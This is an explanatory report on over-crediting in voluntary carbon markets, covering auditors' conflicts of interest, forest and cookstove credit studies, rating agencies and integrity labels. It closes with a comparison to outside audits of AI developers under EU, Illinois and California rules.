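China's power companies forged evidence about coal they had burned. Auditors in the voluntary carbon market, where no law requires companies to buy credits, have a harder job because they check claims about emissions that never took place. Sales of credits fell from a peak of about $2 billion in 2021 to about $500 million in 2024 as doubts about them spread, according to *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, a podcast from the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center for Energy Policy.

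### Who issues the credits and who gains from them

Verra, the market's largest registry, is based in Washington and had issued more than 1.3 billion credits by July 2025. A registry publishes methodologies, each a rule book for calculating the credits from one type of project, such as protecting a forest. A project's developer chooses a methodology and, as in the CDM, hires an approved auditor to check the project. Registry staff then review the audit and decide how many credits to issue.

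Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, argue that developers, registries, auditors and buyers all gain when a project claims more credits. Suppose a forest project avoided 100,000 tonnes of emissions but claims 300,000, and credits sell for $5 each. The developer earns $1.5 million instead of $500,000. If the registry charges 20 cents a credit, its income rises from $20,000 to $60,000. The auditor keeps a client, and buyers get a larger supply at a lower price.

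Buyers gain only as long as nobody challenges their claims. Courts in several countries have ruled that companies break consumer law when they call a product carbon-neutral on the basis of offsets, as West, Alford-Jones and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation*.

### The dispute over forest credits

Nearly a quarter of voluntary credits come from projects to prevent deforestation, known as REDD+ projects. Many developers set a project's baseline by extending past deforestation rates into the future, and the baseline usually stayed fixed for ten years.

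West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, checked the baselines of 27 Verra projects in six countries against later forest loss in similar areas. For each project site, they combined several other areas into a "synthetic control" that had lost forest at about the same pace before the project began. They used the control's later losses to estimate what would have happened without the project. For example, if the baseline predicted a loss of 1,000 hectares, the control lost 300 and the site lost 250, the developer would claim to have saved 750 hectares, but the estimated saving would be 50.

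Only six of the 26 sites with usable controls showed some evidence of reduced deforestation. Developers of the 18 projects with enough published data had expected up to 89 million credits by 2020. Comparison with the controls supported 5.5 million of those credits, or about 6%.

Verra's technical review, *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)*, called the study's conclusions "patently unreliable". Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) wanted the study retracted or heavily revised, in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. Several of these critics worked for Space Intelligence, a satellite-mapping company, and one sat on a Verra advisory group, but their objections are specific enough to check.

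Some of the problems with the estimate are arithmetic. West and colleagues compared it with the number of credits developers expected, rather than the roughly 65 million Verra had issued to these projects. Their baseline also included some deforestation from before the projects started. Correcting both errors raises the share of real credits from 6.1% to 9.8%.

Mitchard and colleagues also argue that the satellite data hide part of any real saving, because the data miss some deforestation and report some where none occurred. If the error rates are the same at the project and its control, then:

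Recorded saving = true saving × (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In wet tropical forest, the data detect 83% of deforestation and wrongly flag 0.2% of standing forest as cleared, so a project that saved 1,000 hectares would appear to have saved 828. In the drier parts of Africa, the rates are 19% and 8%, and the same project would appear to have saved 110 hectares. Correcting for the wet-forest error rates everywhere would raise the 9.8% to about 12%. Correcting for the dry-forest rates could completely change the findings for some African projects.

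The choice of controls is a more serious weakness, because it can make the estimate for a single project badly wrong. One project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo protected dense rainforest from logging, but three of its four control areas were mostly savanna and none was in a logging concession. When Mitchard and colleagues removed one filter that West and colleagues had used to select controls, the result reversed for seven sites. A project in Colombia went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its control to 2,500 hectares more.

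Calyx Global, a firm that rates carbon credits, broadly defends the method in *The REDD controversy*, arguing that a control is useful if its past deforestation closely matches the project's. Robert Nasi, a forestry expert outside the dispute, told Mongabay (*REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds*, 2023) that no such prediction is perfect but that the existing baselines were "even less correct".

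Later work supports the general finding of over-crediting more than it supports the 6%:

- A different research team, using individual satellite pixels instead of whole areas, put the share of real credits at 18.5% for 26 projects for which the method of West and colleagues gave 10.5%. Its estimate for its own larger sample was 42%. The two sets of results were only moderately correlated, so the teams agreed better on the total than on which projects were good.
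- Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, examined 52 projects in 12 countries. They linked 35 million of 228 million credits, about 15%, to real reductions, according to Asianet Newsable's *Study reveals most forest-based carbon credits lack real climate impact*.
- *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (2025) combines six evaluations of 44 projects. Developers had oversold the credits about tenfold, although many projects did slow deforestation, according to University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*.

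### Small exaggerations in cookstove projects

An efficient stove reduces emissions only if the household uses it and cooks less on the old one. The carbon dioxide saved also depends on how much of the firewood came from trees that do not grow back. In *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies*, Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya (2024) recalculated the credits of 51 projects in 25 countries, largely by replacing the developers' figures with values from independent research. The projects had generated 26.7 million credits, but the researchers estimated real reductions of about 2.9 million tonnes, an overstatement of 9.2 times (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 11.5).

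| | Average in project reports | Independent field studies |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed stoves in use | 86% | 58% |
| Meals cooked on the new stove | 98% | 52% |
| Meals for which the household also used the old stove | 2% | 68% |

On average, developers also assumed that the non-renewable share of the wood was three times as high as a published model suggested. These exaggerations multiply, so if three inputs are each 40% too high, the project receives 2.7 times as many credits as it should.

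The rules for cookstove credits often permitted overstatement. One widely used methodology accepts a survey that asks whether a household used its new stove in the past week or month. If the household says yes, the developer may assume it will use the stove all the time for the next one or two years, with a discount if it reports also using the old one. The interviewers work for the developer, so people tend to give the answer they think the developer wants. An auditor can follow every rule, confirm that the survey took place and that the answers add up, and still approve an inflated total.

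Firewood projects under that methodology had 23.5 times too many credits, compared with 1.5 times for projects that metered their fuel or used sales records. The first figure is very uncertain (its interval runs from 0 to 49.3), and the second comes from three projects that apparently had not yet received any credits. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues did not visit the 51 projects, so their estimates assume that households there behaved much like those in other studies. Some stove specialists object to reforms that could exclude the poorest households, but Roth, Masera and colleagues (2024) agree in *Excluding poorest is not the answer to over-crediting* that many projects receive too many credits.

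### Estimates across project types

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, many of them from the CDM.

| Project type | Credits that represent real reductions |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a refrigerant by-product | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying sulphur hexafluoride, an industrial gas | 16% |
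| Cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | No statistically significant reduction |
| Improved forest management in the US | No statistically significant reduction |

Of the 972 million credits these estimates cover, about 812 million probably do not represent real reductions. That leaves roughly 16%.

The 16% figure depends on counting wind power and US forest management as zero, although a study can fail to find a significant effect when a small one exists. West, Gill-Wiehl and Haya are among the co-authors, so the assessment is not an independent check on their earlier work. The assessment covers 19% of all credits issued under the main programmes, and the remaining 81% could be better or worse. But Probst and colleagues also left out some likely sources of error, such as forests that burn down after the project has sold its credits.

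### The auditors behind 95 overstated projects

Cynthia Giles, who ran the EPA's enforcement office under President Obama, and the law professor Cary Coglianese asked whether a few bad audit firms were responsible for overstated carbon credits. They studied 95 Verra projects in forest protection, rice growing and cookstoves whose benefits Verra or peer-reviewed research had already found to be substantially overstated. These projects had gone through 305 audits, and 21 of the 33 auditors on Verra's list at the end of 2024 had carried out at least one of them.

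In one case, an auditor saw unattended fires throughout a forest project and still accepted the developer's claim that the fire risk was zero. Giles told Mongabay that she had counted more than 100 such judgements in a single audit. If 100 judgements each favoured the developer by only 1% and the effects multiplied, the project would receive 2.7 times as many credits as it should. In practice, not all of the effects would multiply, but an auditor could favour the client at every step without accepting an absurd figure. Giles and Coglianese attribute this bias to developers choosing and paying their auditors, which can influence even honest people, as the Gujarat section explained.

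The study's design limits what it can prove. Verra issues no credits without an audit, so every overstated project necessarily had an auditor's approval. Projects that auditors rejected would be missing from the sample. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) calls on market participants to publish failed verifications, which would help fill this gap.

The figure of 21 out of 33 also does not show how often auditors fail. If 305 audits had been assigned at random among 33 firms of equal size, almost every firm would have carried out at least one. A busy firm could appear on the list because of a single mistake among hundreds of good audits. The figure does make it unlikely that a handful of firms approved all the bad projects. To test whether having clients pay their auditors caused the errors, researchers would need to compare similar projects whose auditors were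 hired in different ways.

Giles and Coglianese accept much of this. They say their sample does not represent the whole market and describe the result only as "consistent with" a structural problem.

### Verra's defence and the answer to it

Verra replied five days after the editorial appeared. It pointed out that the 95 projects were less than 4% of the 2,485 on its register, and that four auditors had carried out most of the validations in which problems were found. The studies that exposed the overstated credits had not identified poor auditing as the cause. In some cases the developer was the alleged wrongdoer, and Verra thought it unfair to blame auditors for a client's fraud.

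Verra also said that auditors need accreditation under an international arrangement and that its staff review every audit before issuing credits. It said the staff frequently find problems, and then refuse the credits, reduce the number or require the auditor to deal with the fault. Since 2024, Verra has scored auditors on accuracy, consistency and adherence to its standards, and those that score badly must improve or risk suspension. It has also replaced its criticised rules for forest and cookstove projects. When Verra replied in July 2025, no project had completed registration under the new forest methodology, so nobody could yet judge the results.

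Verra argued that the audited party pays for the audit in almost every industry and asked, "Who else would?" It had already rejected a proposal to assign auditors at random, saying an audit could cost twice as much if the auditor came from another region.

Neither 4% nor 21 out of 33 is an error rate, because nobody has tested all of the other 2,390 projects. Verra's point about the four auditors is stronger, and it is compatible with the finding that 21 auditors were involved. But its strength depends on what share of Verra's audits those four firms carry out, which Verra did not give. If they carry out most of the audits, they would be responsible for most of the problems even if they were no worse than their competitors.

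*Caveat emptor*, a post on REDD-Monitor, a blog critical of forest offsets, reproduces Giles and Coglianese's answer. They say the reason for each failure is irrelevant, since the projects did not deserve the credits and many auditors approved them anyway. They argue that developers still hire their own auditors under the new methodologies, and that Verra's income still depends on the number of credits.

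The auditors' trade association also replied, saying that its members check only whether a project follows the registry's rules and that the quality of the credits "remains the responsibility of the program operator". Verra has told buyers that auditors ensure a project's climate impacts are real. If auditors vouch only for compliance with the rules and the registry relies on the auditors, buyers may have no one vouching for the tonne of carbon each credit represents.

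### Chinese rice, C-Quest's stoves and German oil companies

Flooded rice fields emit methane, which farmers can reduce by draining the fields periodically. A project earns credits only if the farmers would otherwise have kept their fields flooded, so an auditor needs good evidence of what they did before. In August 2024, Verra rejected 37 rice projects in China and suspended the four auditors that had worked on them. The UN had suspended CDM auditors in a similar way 15 years earlier. In July 2025, Verra cited its suspensions as proof that its oversight has "real consequences", but it had acted only after its own review let the projects through.

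In June 2024, C-Quest Capital, an American company that distributed cookstoves in Africa and Asia, disclosed alleged misconduct by its former chief executive, including fraud that had produced too many credits. US prosecutors brought criminal charges that October, alleging that managers had manipulated survey data about the stoves. Verra still described the case as active in July 2025. If the allegations are true, the auditors received false data and could have discovered this only by checking with households directly.

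The third case comes from a compulsory scheme in Germany, which requires oil companies to reduce the greenhouse gas emissions of the fuel they sell. The scheme let them count savings from projects at oil fields abroad, many of them in China, such as capturing gas that the operator would otherwise have burned off. In 2024, Germany's environment agency investigated dozens of these projects for suspected fraud, and the government closed the scheme to new projects. Berlin prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into 17 managers and employees of the firms that had audited the projects. The prosecutors treated the auditors as possible participants in the fraud, whereas the auditors in the C-Quest case appear to have been among those deceived.

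### Weak rules, deceived auditors and lenient auditors

The best-supported explanation for over-crediting is that auditors faithfully applied weak rules. The cookstove survey is a clear example, and forest baselines are another. West and colleagues' 2025 article discusses nine forest projects whose deforestation models were at most 11.7% accurate when tested on past data, with three scoring below 1%. Many baselines of this kind still passed validation. The large gap between metered and surveyed stove projects also suggests that the rules are at fault, because developers choose and pay the auditor under both methodologies. Danny Cullenward, a climate economist, told Drilled that under weak methodologies an audit is "effectively window dressing", however good the auditor.

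Gill-Wiehl and colleagues found inflated figures across many developers and countries, usually because developers had chosen the most favourable option the rules allowed. Better estimates of the non-renewable share of firewood had been available for eight years, but every project used higher ones. Deception explains some individual scandals, but there is no sign that it explains the high average overstatement.

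Auditors' leniency is the hardest cause to measure. The ignored fires and the rice suspensions both suggest it. Drilled's reporter also saw an Indian project that claimed to have handed out at least 700,000 LED bulbs but listed only about 20 interviews with users, though the methodology may not have required more. Rules that require a "conservative" assumption let the auditor decide what counts as conservative, so a weak rule gives a lenient auditor more discretion.

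Changing who pays auditors would mainly address their leniency. The registry Isometric already selects and pays its auditors, with money from credit buyers. Even a randomly assigned auditor would have to accept the cookstove survey if the methodology allowed it. Probst told Mongabay, "Even if you fix the audits, you still often have flawed methodologies."

### Credits that Verra could not recover

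In autumn 2025, the carbon credit registry Verra concluded that it had issued 15.2 million too many credits to Kariba, a forest project in Zimbabwe, because the baseline was wrong. Individuals and companies had already used 10.3 million of the excess credits to offset their emissions, according to *Verra doesn't have a good solution for excess crediting* (Badgley, Allen and Chay, 2025).

Verra's rules normally require the developer to cancel or replace excess credits. But Kariba's developer, Carbon Green Investments, had withdrawn the project from the registry in 2024, so Verra could no longer deduct the excess from future credits or penalise the developer's account. It could only ask for compensation. Badgley and colleagues estimate that replacing the used credits would cost about $37 million, even at the price of the lowest-rated forest credits. Verra had less than $24 million in net assets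 at the start of 2025.

Carbon Green Investments replied that Verra had issued the credits after five audits, and asked why Verra had not noticed anything wrong at the time, as REDD-Monitor reports in *The Kariba REDD project reveals a "deep structural flaw" in Verra's carbon credit programme*. South Pole, the broker that had helped sell the credits, voluntarily cancelled 2.5 million unused ones. Badgley and colleagues warn that other developers now have a reason to claim as many credits as they can, sell them, and leave the registry if somebody discovers the error.

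## Rating agencies and integrity labels for carbon credits, from 2020

A registry may be unable to recover excess credits once companies have used them, as Verra found with Kariba, so buyers have good reason to check credits before buying them. But few companies have staff who can assess a forest baseline or a cookstove survey. Several new firms began selling their own assessments of credits as voluntary credit sales grew from $146 million in 2017 to more than $1 billion in 2021, according to Trellis' *These new services are like Consumer Reports, but for carbon offsets*.

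*An Autopsy of the Voluntary Carbon Market* (Panizza, Tripoli and Weder di Mauro, 2026) describes how doubts about the credits stayed mostly among specialists and campaigners until January 2023. That month, The Guardian, Die Zeit and SourceMaterial reported that more than 90% of the Verra rainforest credits they had investigated did not represent real reductions. Prices for such credits then fell by 85%, according to a trade-press report cited in *Assessing and comparing carbon credit rating agencies* (Wawrzynowicz, Krey and Samaniego, 2023).

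Buyers can now use two further checks on credits that an auditor and a registry have already approved. Rating agencies grade individual projects. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, an industry governance body, gives a label to credits issued under rules it considers sound.

### What the agencies rate

The agencies ask much the same questions as the original auditors about additionality, baselines, leakage and reversal. But auditors check a project against the registry's methodology, while the agencies can conclude that the methodology itself gives the wrong answer.

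Wawrzynowicz and colleagues compared four agencies in mid-2023:

| | BeZero | Sylvera | Calyx Global | Renoster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 2020 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
| Approximate staff | 113 | 152 | 21 | 8 |
| Projects rated | Over 315 | Over 150 | Over 370 | 10 in full |
| Scale in 2023 | AAA to D, 8 grades | AAA to D, 8 grades | A+ to E, 10 grades | Number from 0 upwards |
| Ratings open to the public | All | Some | Some | Those older than 6–12 months |

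MSCI, a financial data company, also rates credits and had covered more than 4,000 projects by 2024.

Most of these grades express a probability. BeZero Carbon told the US commodities regulator in 2023 that its rating is an opinion on how likely a credit is to achieve one tonne, and that quality is "probabilistic, not binary". Renoster instead estimates the share of credits that are real, so a score of 0.4 means 40 out of 100 credits represent a tonne each.

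Satellite data are most useful for forest projects, because an agency can measure tree loss without relying on the developer's figures. Sylvera also takes measurements on the ground. Its teams have used drones and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to estimate the carbon stored in trees in Peru, Gabon and the UK, according to Aviation Across America's *Tech startups race to rate carbon offsets* (2022). But a satellite can't show which stove a family cooks on, or whether a company would have built a wind farm without credits. An agency has to answer these questions mainly from project documents and outside research.

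### Who pays for a rating

In 2023 all four agencies earned their money from subscriptions. Their main customers were credit traders, online marketplaces and corporate sustainability departments. BeZero said it neither traded credits nor advised developers, and Calyx and Sylvera said they took no payments from developers or registries. Wawrzynowicz and colleagues found no evident conflict of interest in the public documents, though they could not check for undisclosed arrangements.

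Selling ratings to subscribers removes the most obvious fault of client-pays auditing, but subscribers are not neutral. A company that has not yet bought a credit wants an accurate rating, while a trader holding a million credits would prefer a high one. If an agency has many subscribers, no single trader can easily buy a better grade, but regularly giving low ratings might make the agency's service harder to sell to traders.

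The agencies also have links to developers. Sylvera's rating methods are reviewed by a committee that includes developers and crediting programmes as well as scientists and buyers. Sylvera's *The Gap Between Carbon Credit Quality and Carbon Credit Value* recommends that developers use financial modelling to estimate what higher quality would earn them. If developers became a major source of income for the agencies, the original conflict of interest would return.

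### Labels for whole methodologies

The Integrity Council launched its ten Core Carbon Principles in 2023, covering matters such as additionality, permanence and the governance of the crediting programme. The Council first decides whether a programme, such as Verra's, meets its requirements, then assesses the programme's methodologies. Credits can carry the Council's label only if both the programme and the methodology pass. ESG News' *ICVCM Approves GCC Standard And Sets Tougher Conditions For Carbon Credit Integrity* explains that the Integrity Council's approval of the Global Carbon Council, a programme based in Qatar, did not label any of that programme's credits.

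By then the Council had approved nine programmes and 40 methodologies, according to Eco-Business' *ICVCM approves another carbon credit standard, mangrove restoration rules as high integrity*. Its main decisions include:

| Project type | Decision |
|---|---|
| Renewable energy | Rejected existing methodologies in 2024; approved a new Verra methodology in May 2026 |
| Forest protection (REDD+) | Approved Verra's new methodology, VM0048 |
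| Coal-mine methane | Approved Verra's methodology in May 2026 |
| Rice growing and landfill gas | Approved Verra's methodologies in August 2026 |

The Council rejected the older renewable-energy rules because their tests of additionality were too weak, the same problem researchers had found in the Clean Development Mechanism. According to Verra (2026), the newly approved rules cover wind, solar, geothermal, small hydropower, wave and tidal projects, and open the label to projects in more countries.

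The Council never ruled on some of the most criticised methodologies, so their credits have no label. Calyx Global notes that Verra's programme itself excluded its old forest-protection methodologies and one for cookstoves. The Council's chief executive, Amy Merrill, told S&P Global that labelled credits were scarce partly because large programmes had held back many of their credits while projects moved to new rules. In 2025 the label covered 49 million unused credits from just 125 projects, according to MSCI's *2025 State of Integrity in the Global Carbon-Credit Market* (2025).

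Assessing methodologies is efficient because one decision can cover hundreds of projects. It also addresses the best-supported cause of over-crediting, which is auditors faithfully applying weak rules. But a sound methodology does not stop a developer from entering false data. Under the new rice methodology that Verra (2026) describes, for example, someone still has to establish how farmers managed their fields before the project, as was also necessary for the 37 Chinese projects that Verra rejected in 2024.

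### Disagreement over six forest projects

On 2 June 2023, Wawrzynowicz and colleagues looked up six forest projects that BeZero, Calyx and Sylvera had all rated. Three of the results were:

| Project | BeZero (AAA to D) | Calyx (A to E) | Sylvera (Tier 1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecomapua, Brazil | C | D | Tier 1 |
| Keo Seima, Cambodia | A | E | Tier 1, under review |
| Mai Ndombe, Democratic Republic of the Congo | B | E | Tier 2, under review |

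The agencies disagreed less about the other three projects, and all of them gave two of the three low ratings. Calyx gave its lowest grade to every project except Ecomapua.

The figures for Calyx and Sylvera come from a marketplace that had merged Calyx's ten grades into five and Sylvera's eight into three, so some differences could be larger or smaller than they appear. The same letter also meant different things on the original scales, where a B was BeZero's sixth-best grade out of eight but Calyx's fourth-best out of ten. But no conversion of the scales could reconcile the ratings of Ecomapua, which one agency put in its top tier and the other two put close to the bottom.

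Part of the disagreement may come from how the agencies combine their findings. Suppose a project measured its emissions perfectly but would certainly have gone ahead without credits, so none of its credits represents an additional emissions reduction. In 2023 Renoster would have given it zero, and Calyx would have given it its lowest grade. Sylvera would have given it its lowest grade or, in at most 10% of such cases, its second-lowest. BeZero's rules allowed a rating as high as BB, its fifth-best grade, though most such projects received a B or C.

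The agencies also test different things. BeZero and Calyx examined whether a forest project had set aside enough spare credits to cover future fires or logging, but Sylvera did not. Calyx and Sylvera asked whether the carbon would stay stored for 100 years, a benchmark that BeZero did not use. Wawrzynowicz and colleagues judged Calyx's approach the most stringent, but they compared only written methods and did not check the agencies' data, models or calculations, so their comparison does not show whether an agency's rating of a particular project is correct.

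Calyx has since adopted a scale from AAA to D, similar to its competitors', but kept its method of assessment, according to Calyx Global's *A new GHG rating scale*. The shared style of scale makes the agencies' grades look more comparable than they are. In February 2026, Calyx was still explaining to subscribers that its ratings differ from other agencies' because each agency groups and scores risks differently (Calyx Global, 2026).

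Six projects are far too few to estimate how often the agencies agree, and there is no good evidence from a larger sample. The comparison also predates most of the changes the agencies made in response to criticism.

### Ratings, labels and prices

If buyers trust the ratings, better-rated credits should cost more, and the agencies report that they do. BeZero Carbon's *Towards efficiency* reports that each step up the agency's scale added about 30% to a credit's price on average. At that rate, a credit that costs $5 with a B would cost about $11 with an A, three steps higher. For nature-based projects, the premium was 20% a step. Sylvera reports that tree-planting credits it rated BBB+ averaged more than $26, compared with $14 for those rated BB-, although the two groups had cost about the same at the start of 2025.

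These firms sell ratings, so they benefit from evidence that ratings matter. MSCI (2024), which also sells ratings, was more cautious. It found that higher-rated credits cost more across the market, but that the link between rating and price "remains variable" for individual projects.

Records of actual sales, however, suggest that higher prices do not reliably indicate better credits. Researchers from MIT and several European institutions studied more than 7,200 sales by a large broker between 2018 and 2024, in which about 1,200 companies bought credits from 400 projects. Buyer identity explained 62% of the variation in price, according to MIT Sloan's *Carbon credit prices driven more by buyer identity than climate impact* (2026), though chance may account for part of that figure because the companies made only about six purchases each on average. Forest-protection and cookstove credits,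 which independent assessors rate poorly, sold for two to more than four times as much as credits from waste management or industrial efficiency. The abstract of the study, *The Market for Voluntary Carbon Offsets*, adds that companies with explicit sustainability commitments did not pay more than others.

Both sets of findings can be true. Buyers may pay more for a better rating among tree-planting projects and still prefer a doubtful forest project to a reliable landfill project because the forest makes a better story. Ratings may also have gained influence since 2024, when the broker's data end. Pedraza, Williams and Zeni (2026) found in *Where Firms Retire Carbon Offsets* that companies opening a subsidiary in a country start using more credits from there, and that these credits come from lower-quality projects than their others. Prices also follow quality less closely where such local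 buyers dominate demand.

Credits with the Council's label also sell at a premium averaging up to 25%, according to Stone's *Study*, a report in the trade publication BusinessGreen. The label may have caused the premium, but labelled credits also tend to come from newer methodologies, which buyers might have preferred anyway.

A high price shows only that somebody valued the credit. Researchers could test whether ratings predict real reductions by recording the grades of a large group of forest projects and, five years later, checking those grades against results measured with control areas, as West and colleagues did with baselines. Good evidence of this kind is lacking for both ratings and labels. Calyx has compared its ratings of labelled and unlabelled credits, but it describes its approach as aligned with the Council's principles, so agreement between its ratings and the labels would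 not independently confirm either.

### Whether another layer helps

The best argument for ratings is that they come from firms the developer did not hire. Agencies can also revise them. In 2023 BeZero and Sylvera reviewed each project at least once a year and after events such as a fire, whereas a forest project's baseline usually stayed fixed for ten years. Disagreement between agencies can also be useful, because a buyer who sees one give Keo Seima an A and another an E learns that the project's quality is uncertain, which the registry's approval would not have shown.

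However, several opinions based on the same evidence are worth less than they seem. Renoster told Wawrzynowicz and colleagues that it relied only on data that projects must publish. Such an agency can spot an implausible baseline, but if a developer has invented survey answers, they may deceive every agency that reads the survey. Satellite images and field measurements add more because the developer does not control them. A second reviewer of AI evaluations would face the same limit if it saw only the developer's test report.

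Disagreement also lets sellers shop for ratings. Suppose three agencies each have a 20% chance of overrating a poor project, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one overrates it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, and the seller can advertise only that rating. A buyer who relies on the lowest of the three ratings would be misled less than 1% of the time, but would also turn down some good projects. If the agencies make the same mistakes because they read the same documents, both figures move towards 20%.

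Buyers need money and expertise to check several ratings, though the agencies were supposed to reduce the need for both. In a survey of 44 organisations that Wawrzynowicz and colleagues cite, some buyers said the agencies added to the confusion. Manning (2026) writes in *What Makes a Carbon Credit Buyable?* that ratings and stricter methodologies have made credits more credible, but that many first-time buyers now feel they must become carbon market experts.

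The usual cautionary example is the agencies that rated mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that issued the securities chose and paid the agencies, and many securities with top ratings later failed. Wawrzynowicz and colleagues suggest adapting the oversight rules for financial rating agencies to carbon ratings. The subscription model avoids the worst of this conflict of interest, but errors in carbon ratings are harder to detect than errors in bond ratings. A missed payment exposes an overly generous bond rating. Because a worthless carbon credit never defaults, an inaccurate rating can go unnoticed unless researchers return to the project and measure what it achieved.

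## How AI developers' own tests came to be checked by outsiders, 2023 to 2026

Outside checks on AI developers, like carbon ratings, began without a law requiring them. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with help from independent experts. Within a year, those three had published safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities each company will test for and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. A safety framework serves part of the purpose of a monitoring plan, but the company itself approves the framework and can change it.

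### Invited testers and the EU code

Some outsiders tested models at the developers' invitation. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a team that later became the non-profit METR tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. According to OpenAI, the team did not have the final version of the model and could not train it further to bring out more of its abilities. From 2024, government institutes in Britain and the US tested some models before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies.

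Most outside assessors had less access than that. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that most assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. Developers that allowed deeper access usually did so under private contracts, and they could strongly influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the assessor published.

The EU was the first to include outside evaluation in its AI rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that describes one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to test these models and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too.

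The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process. A developer can also skip it after searching early for an evaluator, for instance with a public call lasting 20 working days, and finding nobody qualified. In that case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

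This last rule is much weaker than the conservative default values of the US sulphur market, because the developer decides how much a missing evaluation should count. The developer also chooses the evaluators. It sends its framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, but has to publish summaries only as far as this helps manage the risks. Signing is optional, and Meta declined, though the Act's duties also bind companies that do not sign. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

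California passed its own law, SB 53, in September 2025. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the law lets companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the technical expertise. It requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies powers to verify their claims. New York and Illinois then adopted similar frameworks.

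### Four state laws on auditors

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Skadden's briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and Connecticut passed laws on AI auditors the same year, but neither state requires developers to hire one.

| Law | Start | Independence | Access | Publication |
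|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 1 January 2028 | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; the fee may not depend on the result | All materials the auditor reasonably needs, without redactions | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days |
| California SB 813 | State criteria for verifiers due by 1 January 2028 | No control by the assessed company; market-rate fees allowed, but not fees that depend on the result | No specific right | Verifiers report each year on their methods and funding to the state |
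| California AB 1405 | Only registered auditors may work from 1 January 2029 | No auditing of one's own work; a 12-month gap for certain former employees | Auditors must disclose serious gaps in their access | The report goes to the audited company, which need not publish it |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Pilot from 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2030 | Each verifier proposes its own conflict-of-interest policy | No specific right | Companies must take part in a way that is "transparent to the public" |

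The Illinois entries follow the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the legislature could still amend. The bill covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on their risk assessments when they release a new model. The auditor judges whether the company has "substantially complied" with these duties, describes any important deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.

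The Illinois audit therefore checks a company's conduct and does not repeat its tests. If a framework promises five days of testing before each release to see whether a model helps with biological weapons, the auditor can confirm that the tests lasted five days and that the company reported the results. But the bill doesn't require the auditor to judge whether five days was enough. Auditors of cookstove projects approved inflated credits in this way while following every rule. The auditor's one way to challenge a weak test is the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which is among the duties it checks. It could object if the company presented five days of light testing as proof of safety.

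One practical reason to audit developers' conduct is that few auditors could justify certifying a model as safe if a law required it. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) reports that assessors still find it very hard to build tests that reliably measure what they want to know.

The Illinois auditor may see unredacted documents, but the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes or making copies. These limits protect trade secrets and security. EU emissions rules require a colleague to review a verifier's work afterwards, and the Illinois limits could make such a review hard because the auditor's file might contain little of the evidence.

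Redaction also limits what regulators can see. The company redacts sensitive material from the report before publishing it, and sends the same redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both offices can ask to see the report, but the company may still redact it. An EU emissions authority, by contrast, can ask for the verifier's file. The AI company must describe and justify each redaction where it can do so safely, which at least shows readers that something is missing.

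The Illinois General Assembly set the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the smallest annual revenue the bill covers. The fine alone would probably not deter a company that could release a major model a month earlier by skipping an audit, though a public lawsuit by the attorney general might. The bill sets no penalty for careless auditors.

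### California's register and its designated verifiers

California has done more to regulate AI auditors than to create work for them. Under AB 1405, the Government Operations Agency must set up a public register of auditors by 2029 (text reproduced in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From then on, only registered auditors may check whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. To register, an auditor submits its contact details, its procedures, any accreditations it holds and a description of up to 500 words.

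This is much less demanding than EU accreditation. The act does not require the agency to visit an auditor's office, read its files or watch it work before registering it. Anyone can report misconduct. The agency may investigate, and may remove an auditor after giving it a chance to correct or contest the fault. The register must state that inclusion is not an endorsement. Licensed accountants can meet many of the requirements by following their own profession's rules, which may help large accounting firms enter the market.

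AB 1405 is stricter about the report itself, which must describe the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any serious gaps in evidence or access. A company can still refuse to show an auditor something, but the auditor must disclose the refusal. The auditor must also keep the evidence supporting its conclusions for at least ten years.

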